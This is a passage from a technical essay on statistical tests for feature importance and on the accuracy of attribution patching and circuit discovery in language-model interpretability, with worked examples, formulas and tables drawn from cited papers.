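The spread also shrinks at a different rate at zero. Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation in the first row but cut it to a quarter in the second, because the $4\mu^2/n$ term is zero there. The remaining variation is skewed rather than normal.

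An analyst who overlooked this would calculate a standard error from the test data in the usual way. If the true mean were 0, the 95% interval would exclude it about 8% of the time, mostly by falling entirely below zero. A one-sided test for positive importance would give a false positive about 2.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

That error is fairly harmless, but more complicated models can produce much worse ones. If a feature adds nothing, the best model with it and the best model without it are the same function, so their errors don't differ on any observation. A comparison of fitted models then reflects only their mistakes in approximating that function. Williamson and colleagues explain that, depending on how the models are fitted, the false-positive rate can either rise uncontrollably or shrink toward zero.

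Other measures have the same weakness. Permutation importance measures how much a model's predictions worsen when a feature's values are shuffled. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), it has no fully valid test. *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy* (2026) describes a similar problem for indirect effects, where a treatment changes an intermediate variable that in turn changes the outcome. The indirect effect is the product of the two links, and its influence function is zero when both links are zero.

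### Scoring the two models on separate data

Williamson and colleagues restore the normal distribution by scoring the two models on different observations. With six equal parts of a dataset, their procedure works as follows:

1. For each of three parts, train the full model on the rest of the data and score it on that part.
2. For each of the other three parts, do the same with the model that lacks the feature.
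3. Subtract the second average score from the first, and calculate the standard error as for any two independent samples.
4. Conclude that the feature matters if the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors, the threshold for a one-sided 5% test.

Even if the two models are identical, their scores now vary independently, so the difference has an ordinary standard error. Cross-fitting, which means training and scoring a model on different parts of the data, instead prevents a flexible model from looking better than it is on data it has already seen. In simulations with 100 to 4,000 observations, the test's false-positive rate stayed at the intended 5% with cross-fitting but exceeded 5% without it. For the feature with an importance of 0.236, the test had high power at every sample size.

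Splitting the test data makes smaller effects much harder to detect, because noise no longer cancels. In the mean example, dividing the 100 test observations into two groups of 50 raises the standard deviation from 0.024 to 0.28 when the true mean is zero. If the true mean is 0.5, the power of a one-sided test falls from 78% to 19%.

The test can still find strong effects in moderate samples. Williamson and colleagues applied it to 611 HIV viruses to find which groups of genetic features help predict whether an antibody called VRC01 neutralizes a virus. Five of the 13 groups had p-values below 0.00001, led by the sites where the virus binds to human immune cells. Laboratory experiments had already shown that changes at those sites alter a virus's sensitivity to the antibody.

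### Testing against a threshold

In a large enough sample, a test will detect importance that is too small to matter, so Williamson and colleagues also let the researcher choose a threshold $\beta$ and test whether the importance lies between 0 and $\beta$. The procedure subtracts $\beta$ from the estimated importance before dividing by the standard error. The test still needs separate observations for the two models because the range includes zero.

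Their simulations cover only a threshold of zero. In the mean example, with a threshold of 0.05 and 100 test observations, the false-positive rate is about 3% if the true importance is zero and just under 5% if it is exactly 0.05. Raising the threshold from zero to 0.05 lowers power at a true mean of 0.5 from 19% to 15%.

Showing that the importance is below the threshold requires an equivalence test, which Halsey recommends, and can take a lot of data. If the true mean is 0, showing with 80% power that the importance is below 0.05 would take about 20,000 test observations. Testing the mean directly would take about 170, but a researcher comparing two neural networks has no quantity that simple to test.

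### Zipper's overlapping splits

Chen and colleagues recover some of the lost power by letting the two groups of test observations overlap. Their method, Zipper, scores the full model on one group and the reduced model on the other. If the feature is useless, the shared observations contribute almost nothing to the difference between the scores, but the unshared ones vary enough for a test based on the normal distribution. The shared observations also make a useful feature easier to detect, because the same noise affects both models' scores and partly cancels.

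A setting called the slider, $\tau$, is the share of each group that also belongs to the other. At 0 the groups are separate, and at 1 they are identical and the original problem returns. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving a fixed number $n_0$ of unshared observations in each group, such as 30 or 50, which gives

$$\tau=\frac{n-2n_0}{n-n_0}$$

They also suggest a maximum of 0.9. With 100 test observations and $n_0=30$, each group has 70 observations, 40 of which are in both groups. In the mean example, this raises the power from 19% to about 40%.

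Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which two features had no effect on the outcome. The table gives the false-positive rates of one-sided 5% tests with 500 observations and a normally distributed outcome. One competing method adds random noise to the differences so they no longer vanish, but nobody has a reliable rule for how much noise to add.

| Method | 5 features in total | 1,000 features in total |
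|---|---|---|
| Same observations for both models | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| Same observations with added noise | 10.2% | 35.0% |
| Separate observations | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Zipper | 3.9% | 4.3% |

To measure power, they gave the two features coefficients of 1, compared with 5 for the features that mattered most. With five features and 500 observations, Zipper detected the effect 44% of the time, and the test with separate observations detected it 10.5% of the time. With 1,000 observations, the rates rose to 87% and 14%, so the test with separate observations still detected the effect less often than Zipper did with 500. Zipper's advantage was small in harder settings. Its detection rate was 9.5% against 7.7% with 200 observations, and 10.4% against 7.7% with 1,000 observations and 1,000 features.

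A second set of simulations tested increasing amounts of overlap, with 500 observations in each simulation and somewhat larger effects for the power calculation.

| Slider | False positives, 5 features, normal outcome | False positives, 1,000 features, yes/no outcome | Power, 5 features, normal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 72.0% |
| 0.8 | 4.9% | 5.6% | 98.5% |
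| 0.9 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.99 | 2.2% | 20.9% | not reported |

With $n_0=50$ and 500 observations, the recommended rule sets the slider to 0.89, close to the setting that produced 9.5% false positives. The main simulations used this rule and produced 5.6% false positives for the same kind of data, but a researcher with many features would be safer with a slider of 0.8. *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning* (2026), which adapts Zipper to decide how many dimensions a prediction needs, uses 0.8 in its simulations.

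Chen and colleagues also analyzed body measurements from 252 men, testing whether each of ten circumferences helps predict body fat once age, weight and height are known. After a Bonferroni correction, the abdomen and hips were significant with Zipper, but only the abdomen was significant with the test that uses separate observations. The p-value for the hips was 0.0004 with Zipper and 0.29 with separate observations. Nobody knows the true importance in real data, so the hip result could be a false positive, although a published body-fat index uses both waist and hip measurements.

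For the chest, the order reversed, with a p-value of 0.10 from Zipper and 0.01 from separate observations. Part of such a difference may come from which men happened to be in each group. *AICO* (2025), which presents another test of feature significance, calls this problem the "split lottery" and reduces it by rotating the data through several training and test sets. It reports that five sets are enough for high power in practice. The Bonferroni correction for combining results across sets becomes stricter with more sets.

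### Newer tests

Several recent methods try to give up less data. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) studies an approach that trains only one prediction model, with every feature included. To test a feature, the approach replaces each of its values with a random one that is plausible given the person's other features, then measures how much the predictions worsen.

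For a useless feature, the estimated importance goes to zero if either the prediction model or the method for drawing replacement values is accurate. An accurate model ignores the feature, so changing its value has no effect. Accurate replacement values are as compatible with the outcome as the old ones, so even a model that wrongly uses the feature does no worse on average. Comparing two separately trained models lacks this protection, because it depends on their errors canceling. The influence function still vanishes when the true importance is zero, so Reyero Lobo and colleagues have to correct the estimated variance to get a valid test.

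*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) avoids splitting the data into training and test sets. In its simulations, this increased statistical power, most clearly in smaller samples. It also improved the prediction model, which in one comparison explained 91% of the variance when trained on all the data and 88.6% when some was held back.

Morzywołek and colleagues avoid the flat point. They study which features affect how much a person benefits from a treatment. For each kind of person, they compare the predicted benefit with and without a feature. The difference can be positive or negative, so zero is no longer the lowest possible value. In the mean example, this amounts to testing $\mu$ instead of $\mu^2$. The differences across all kinds of people form a function, which is harder to estimate than a single number, so they first smooth it in a way that preserves enough information to recover the original.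 Their test can then detect a feature that matters for only some people.

Separate samples remain useful when no such reformulation is available. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) uses them to test whether a treatment's effect varies between people. *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025) reviews the alternatives and finds that existing corrections generally remain valid at zero by being less precise. It also describes Hudson's 2023 estimator, which converges faster when the importance is zero but gives invalid confidence intervals when the importance is only close to zero.

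### Ranking features with nearly equal scores

Two features can both have clearly nonzero scores that are too close together to rank. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides a test for this problem. It applies to Shapley values, LIME scores and many measures that average a feature's effect over a sample. If the error rate $\alpha$ is chosen in advance, all the ranks the test verifies are correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

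The procedure sorts the features by estimated score and compares the first with every feature below it. If the first passes every comparison, the procedure moves to the second, and it stops at the first feature that fails. In the simplest case, where only the runner-up is close, the leader passes at a 5% error rate if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}}>1.96$$

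Suppose the top two scores are 0.10 and 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.01. The gap is 2.1 times its standard error, so the leader passes. If the second score were 0.08, the gap would be only 1.4 times its standard error and the order would remain uncertain. The threshold is higher than the usual 1.645 for a one-sided test because the researcher picks the leader after seeing the scores, and it may rank first partly by chance. The test needs no further correction for the number of other scores, because the leader must pass against all of them.

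The formula also gives a rough sample size for ranking two features. If the individual contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the scores differ by 0.01, each feature needs about $(1.96/0.01)^2\times(0.1^2+0.1^2)=768$ samples. If the true scores are equal, more sampling cannot produce a reliable ranking.

A researcher can't keep sampling until the test passes, because each repeated test adds another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. When StableSHAP can't separate two features, it discards their samples and draws a larger new set for both. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples but requires stronger evidence, using a test that remains valid however often the researcher checks it.

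They tested these methods on neural networks trained on five datasets, explaining 30 cases from each and repeating every explanation 50 times. When they applied the basic procedure to existing Shapley estimates, the error rate stayed within the chosen limit in all 60 combinations of dataset, method and settings. With a 5% limit, the highest rate for any case was 4%. StableSHAP reached but did not exceed its limits of 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but with a 10% limit it could not verify the order of the top five features for all 30 cases on any dataset within its sampling budget.

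The basic procedure verified few ranks. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, it typically verified only which feature ranked first at a 5% error rate, and for over a quarter of applicants it couldn't verify even that. An explanation that lists five reasons for a rejected loan in order of importance may therefore have little support for most of that order.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, with known standard errors. Kernel SHAP slightly violates independence because it uses the same samples for every feature, but its error rates stayed within the limits. The experiments had no exact scores to check against, so Goldwasser and Hooker treated the most common ranking over the 50 runs as correct. This is reasonable when scores differ clearly but less secure when they are nearly tied.

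For explanations of individual predictions, the guarantee applies to one fixed model, and retraining can change the true order of the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares 50 models trained on the same breast-cancer data. Two measurements of tumor cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. More samples from a single model would make its ranking more certain but would not show which measurement matters more in the population.

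When some features can't be reliably ranked against each other, a researcher can group them into tiers. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives the example of two features that can't be reliably ordered but both rank above a third. Its method calculates a range for each score to reflect uncertainty in a decision tree's predictions, and ranks one feature above another only if its range lies entirely above the other's.

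## Attribution patching and the components it misses

Some of the tests above require training a new model for every feature, which is practical for a few dozen features. Language models have far more components. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token. Activation patching measures the effect of each activation exactly, but requires a separate run of the model for each one.

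Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs and one gradient calculation. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", and on an alternative prompt, such as "City: Beijing, Country:", and saves every activation. A backward pass through the clean run then computes the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. The estimated effect of replacing component $n$ is the change in its activation times the gradient:

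$$\hat I(n)=\bigl(n(x^{\text{alt}})-n(x^{\text{clean}})\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x^{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $y$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "Spain". The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from the old activation to the new one.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use these estimates as a filter. They rank the components by the absolute value of the estimate, then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. This catches overestimates but misses components whose estimates are wrongly zero, because they rank too low to be patched.

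### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false zeros. One is saturation, which mostly affects attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head computes a score for each token it can use and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one token's score changes, that token's weight follows a sigmoid curve, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

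Suppose that patching moves $z$ from 8 to 0. The slope at 8 is 0.000335, so the linear estimate is that the weight falls by 8 × 0.000335 = 0.0027. It actually falls by 0.50, from 0.9997 to 0.50, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 186.

The other cause is cancellation between paths. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers read from and add to, so a component can affect the prediction both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the linear approximation overestimates the magnitude of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total shrinks to 0.01. A 10% error in the other direction would give 0.19, but this overestimate does less harm because exact patching would correct it.

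Unlike the zeros from cancellation in Shapley values, this near-zero result is an approximation error, because the correct score is 0.10.

### The repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, deals with saturation by recomputing the attention weights. Each attention weight depends on how well a query vector from one token matches a key vector from another. AtP\* combines the saved queries and keys from the two runs to get the exact new weights, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the sigmoid example, it would start from the true fall of 0.50 instead of 0.0027. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

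For cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer. It then combines the estimates:

$$\hat c(n)=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\hat I_\ell(n)\bigr|$$

where $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The sum has only $L-1$ useful terms, because blocking the component's own layer removes its direct effect as well.

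Suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The combined score is 1.22/23 = 0.053. This is about half the true effect but five times the original estimate, which may be enough to put the component on the list for exact patching.

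To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons that had ranked far too low before this repair. They divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect, a ratio that would be 10 in the example above. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Two of the three had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which fits cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

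The AtP\* paper tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared how many model runs each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that relied only on exact patching, such as patching components in groups, and AtP\* did better still. Only a small minority of the important components had false zeros. The methods did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated prompts from a large text collection than on carefully matched prompts.

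The repairs are not always worth the extra computation. Cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompt, so blocking layers helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, but for many prompts they recommend only the attention repair for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons. AtP\* did notably worse on one task when they reversed the experiment, running the alternative prompt and patching in activations from the clean one, and they could not explain why.

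### Larger components

These results concern individual neurons and parts of attention heads. Replacing a whole layer changes much more at once, so a linear estimate has to stay accurate over a larger change. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching on prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". For the outputs of whole MLP layers (the layers that contain the neurons) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two methods was only 0.006.

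RelP replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats quantities such as attention weights as constants during the backward pass. RelP needs the same two runs and one backward pass, and it raised the correlation to 0.956.

Linear estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and exact effects for connections between components. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the exact effects and overstated them by a factor of about two. In one case, the output changed quickly at first and then leveled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the full effect.

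### Bounding the effects still missed

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues designed a diagnostic that limits how large any missed effect could be. It sets aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP\* scores and tests the rest together:

1. Build a random subset in which each component has a small probability $p$ of appearing. The experiments used 1% or 3%.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the output.
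3. Repeat with new subsets.
4. For each component, subtract the average change in runs that left it out from the average change in runs that included it.

If effects simply add up, this difference estimates the component's own effect, because every other component is equally likely to appear in both groups of runs. The next step is to test whether the effect could be as large as some threshold $\theta$:

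$$t=\frac{\theta-|\bar i_+-\bar i_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_++s_-^2/m_-}}$$

Here $\bar i_+$ and $\bar i_-$ are the average changes with and without the component, $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the numbers of runs. This is Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. As in an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least $\theta$, so a large $t$ is evidence that the effect is small.

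The diagnostic repeats the test for every component outside the top 1,024 and keeps the largest p-value. The smallest $\theta$ for which that p-value is below 1% is a 99% upper confidence bound on every missed effect. The bound needs no Bonferroni correction because every component has to pass the test. The number of components still matters because the bound depends on whichever one looks largest by chance.

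For example, suppose a million components all have no effect, the output changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a researcher makes 10,000 runs with $p$ at 3%. Each component appears in about 300 runs, so its estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.006. For a single component with an estimate of exactly zero, the bound would be 0.014. Among a million components, the largest estimate will be nearly five standard errors from zero by chance, which raises the bound to about 0.04. Patching every component separately would give exact answers but take 100 times as many runs.

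On a single pair of prompts where AtP\* had missed a component with a sizable effect, the diagnostic's bound approached the size of that effect reasonably early. On a set of many prompts with no large misses, the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew. The diagnostic takes relatively little compute in the second case because each run can use a different pair of prompts, and it took much less than exact patching of 1,024 components on every pair.

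The test assumes that the recorded changes are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to be true, but they note that a bootstrap may be more reliable. The assumption that effects add up is more of a concern. If pairs of components interact, the average estimate for component $n$ becomes

$$I(n)+p\sum_{n'\neq n}\sigma_{nn'}$$

where $I(n)$ is its true effect and $\sigma_{nn'}$ is the extra change from patching it together with component $n'$. If the true effect is 0.50 and the interactions add up to −10, then with $p$ at 3% the estimate averages 0.20. More runs would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number. Lowering $p$ to 1% would raise the estimate to 0.40, but each component would then appear in a third as many runs.

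The bound also applies only to the prompts in the test, and with several prompts it limits the average effect. A component that changes the output by 1.0 on one of 120 prompt pairs and does nothing on the others has an average effect of about 0.008, well below the bound of 0.04 in the example. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to only one name. Effects with opposite signs on different prompts can also average to zero.

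### Components that cover for each other

Even exact patching can give a score of zero to a component that matters, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a circuit with a backup component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens inside a single attention head. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens carry values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

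The gradient is zero here too. If $s_k$ is the weight on token $k$ and $g_k$ is how strongly the output responds to that weight, the gradient for token $j$'s score is

$$s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

For the first token this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. The result is zero because raising the first token's score only moves weight to it from the second token, which is equally useful.

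AtP\* cannot fix this, because recomputing the weights after a single change also gives zero. The random-subset diagnostic barely detects it. When $p$ is 3%, only 3% of the subsets that include one of the two scores also include the other, so the estimated effect of each score is 0.03, although together they determine the whole output.

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass to approximate what would happen if several scores changed together. It outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for finding the parts of a model that perform a task. But *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that GIM estimated the effect of patching one head alone less accurately than plain attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because they test estimates of different quantities.

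### A second-order correction

AtP\* was the starting point in March 2024. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed a more general correction, based on how the gradient itself changes during a patch. They split the error of attribution patching into two parts:

$$I(n)-\hat I(n)=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\text{remainder}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. One additional backward pass computes $H\delta$ without building the whole matrix. Adding the second-order term to the original estimate leaves only the remainder as error.

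Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. When they tried to correct the estimates using only the component's curvature, the error exceeded 750%.

Correcting every component is often unnecessary, so they also define a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. With a fixed threshold of 0.3, they corrected only the components above it:

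| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

Correcting every attention head in these models reduced the typical error by 72% to 90%, so correcting only the heads that the threshold flags misses much of the possible gain in accuracy. The share of flagged components also depends on the sample. The same threshold flagged 40% of 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

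The method partly corrects a false zero for one attention head in GPT-2. The head detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest effect of the model's 144 heads on completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its true effect is 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

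A severely saturated component is harder to repair. In the sigmoid example the reliability score is 4.0, so the method would flag it, but a single correction barely helps. Zhang and Wang also offer a version that divides the patch into smaller steps and applies the correction at each one. For the same example, the methods give:

| Method | Estimated fall in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0027 |
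| One second-order correction | 0.013 |
| Five smaller steps | 0.48 |
| Exact value | 0.50 |

Five steps take ten backward passes per head instead of one, but they can be necessary because a single correction may overshoot. For the five most important heads in Pythia-410M on the name-completion task, one correction raised the average error from 22% to 47%, while five steps lowered it to 18%. On factual questions, even five steps helped little, cutting the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 53% to 49%.

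The reliability score is least informative when the original estimate is near zero, because it divides by that estimate. A component with an estimate of 0.0001 and a correction of 0.0002 gets a score of 2.0, although both numbers may be too small to matter. If the output is flat around the original activation, the estimate and the correction are both zero, even if the output changes farther from that point. Zhang and Wang report that the score identifies unreliable estimates almost perfectly once they leave out the quarter of components with the smallest true effects. It did much worse across all 3,600 components in the Pythia sample, which suggests that most of its errors come from the components with the smallest effects.

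For estimates near zero, they recommend a limit on the absolute error instead. That limit depends on how fast the curvature changes during the patch, which they estimated from three points along the way. The resulting limit on the remainder held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is a useful check but not a guarantee.

Zhang and Wang also compared their second-order correction with AtP\* on attention heads in Pythia-410M. AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and their correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe its gradient dropping as suppressing components whose activation region changes. The original AtP\* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, so it might perform differently.

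### Measuring a few components exactly

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, took a different approach, called GUIDED-AP. Instead of calculating the error from derivatives, they measure it on a small sample and adjust the remaining estimates. For a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B and a budget of 256 exact measurements, the procedure is:

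1. Sort the neurons by the size of their attribution-patching estimate and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Draw 64 neurons evenly from the groups, patch each one exactly, and find the median error.
3. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.
4. Add the median error to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.

The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.096, which would be far too large a correction for most neurons.

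A single correction can help thousands of neurons because their errors often have the same sign. Depending on the task, at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign in 43% to 51% of prompt-layer combinations. But the correction has to be calculated from a representative sample of neurons. When Zhang and colleagues used only the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on the name-completion task.

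GUIDED-AP reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The next table compares methods on 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B, with error given as the total absolute error as a share of the total absolute effect.

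| Method | Error, names | Error, facts | Seconds per layer, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| With exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 2.6 |
| AtP\* with exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 1.72% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction of the largest estimates | 1.32% | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 1.23% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 0% | 125 |

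GUIDED-AP can lower average error without reducing the number of false zeros, because it adds the same amount to every unmeasured estimate and so cannot single out a neuron whose effect is much larger than its score. The sample of 64 is also too small to rule such neurons out. Even if none of the 64 had a large hidden effect, by the rule of three up to about 5% of the layer, or roughly 670 neurons, could still have one.

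For one prompt and a model the size of Gemma-2-9B, a researcher can avoid the problem by patching every component. Exact patching took 53 seconds per layer on factual prompts and 125 seconds per layer on the name task. At those speeds, patching all 42 layers would take about 37 to 88 minutes on a single graphics processor.

When there are many prompts, GUIDED-AP can learn a separate correction for each component from exact measurements on earlier prompts. On factual questions, this reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, but on the name task it raised the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they chose which heads to measure by the size of the heads' estimated effects. That choice also limits how well the method can correct false zeros. On factual questions, they measured only 13% to 18% of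 heads, and the rest kept their original scores. The unmeasured heads would probably include any that attribution patching wrongly scores near zero on every prompt.

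## Circuits found from a finite set of prompts

A circuit is the part of a model that researchers identify as responsible for a task. To find one, they score each connection, or edge, between the model's components and average its scores over a set of prompts. They then keep the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and a circuit may contain only 20 of them.

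Because of the cutoff, a small difference in score can decide whether an edge is included in the circuit. This table gives invented scores for four edges on five prompts. A researcher keeps the three edges with the highest scores.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Average with prompt 4 replacing prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
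| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The original prompts give a circuit of A, B and C. A bootstrap sample that omits prompt 1 and includes prompt 4 twice gives A, B and D. Prompt 1 supplied 60% of C's total score, so C drops out without it, and D takes its place although D's average has hardly changed.

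The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits. It divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

Here the circuits share two of four edges, so the overlap is 0.5. An overlap of 1 means the circuits are identical, and 0 means they have no edges in common.

### How much circuits change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat an edge's average score over a finite set of prompts as an estimate of its average over all possible prompts of the same kind. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. The models had to complete a sentence with the right name, give a year later than the one in the prompt, or choose a verb form that agrees with a noun. They mostly scored edges with EAP-IG, a version of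 attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps.

For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and found a circuit from each. The mean overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.561. If two circuits are the same size, this means that they share about 72% of their edges. The average covers very different results:

| Model | Later year | Names | Verb form |
|---|---|---|---|
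| GPT-2 small | not listed | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small comes from a circuit that consists of a single edge. Without it, the average falls to 0.50.

Many of the Llama circuits were also poor explanations. For names and verb forms, their answers differed from the full model's on 66% to 80% of prompts. But poor circuits don't explain all the instability, because the year circuits' answers differed on only 21% of prompts, and those circuits had some of the lowest overlaps.

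Paraphrasing the prompts gave a mean overlap of 0.799, compared with 0.43 for the bootstrap on the same five combinations of model and task, which exclude the verb task. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. Another possibility is that the two experiments used different data. A bootstrap should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size and kind, yet newly generated datasets also gave a high overlap, 0.790. For Llama-3.2-1B on names, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with new datasets, so something besides the resampling probably differed.

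Changing the method's settings can alter the circuit even more than changing the prompts does. For the instruction-trained Llama on the year task, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086, between a circuit with 10 edges and one with 28 that had three edges in common. Part of this low figure reflects the difference in size, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 edges of the smaller one. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so this measure of quality gives little reason to prefer either one.

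### Small scores and noisy scores

To find where the instability starts, Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the name and year tasks. They computed each edge's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. It was often about 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with the fast approximation. They describe a value above 1 as a signal-to-noise ratio below 1.

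This ratio is for a single prompt, but a circuit depends on averages over prompts. Suppose an edge's true average exceeds the cutoff by 10% of that average. If the coefficient of variation is 0.5, about $(1.96\times0.5/0.1)^2=96$ prompts are needed for the estimated average to be above the cutoff in 97.5% of samples. If the coefficient is 1, about 384 are needed. If the gap were 1% of the average, both cases would need 100 times as many prompts.

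A high coefficient of variation can also reflect a small mean rather than noisy scores, because the coefficient grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. If two edges both have scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, but one averages 0.50 and the other 0.005, their coefficients are 0.1 and 10. With 100 prompts, both averages have a standard error of 0.005. If the cutoff is 0.10, the second edge is 19 standard errors below it and will practically never enter the circuit, despite its high coefficient of variation.

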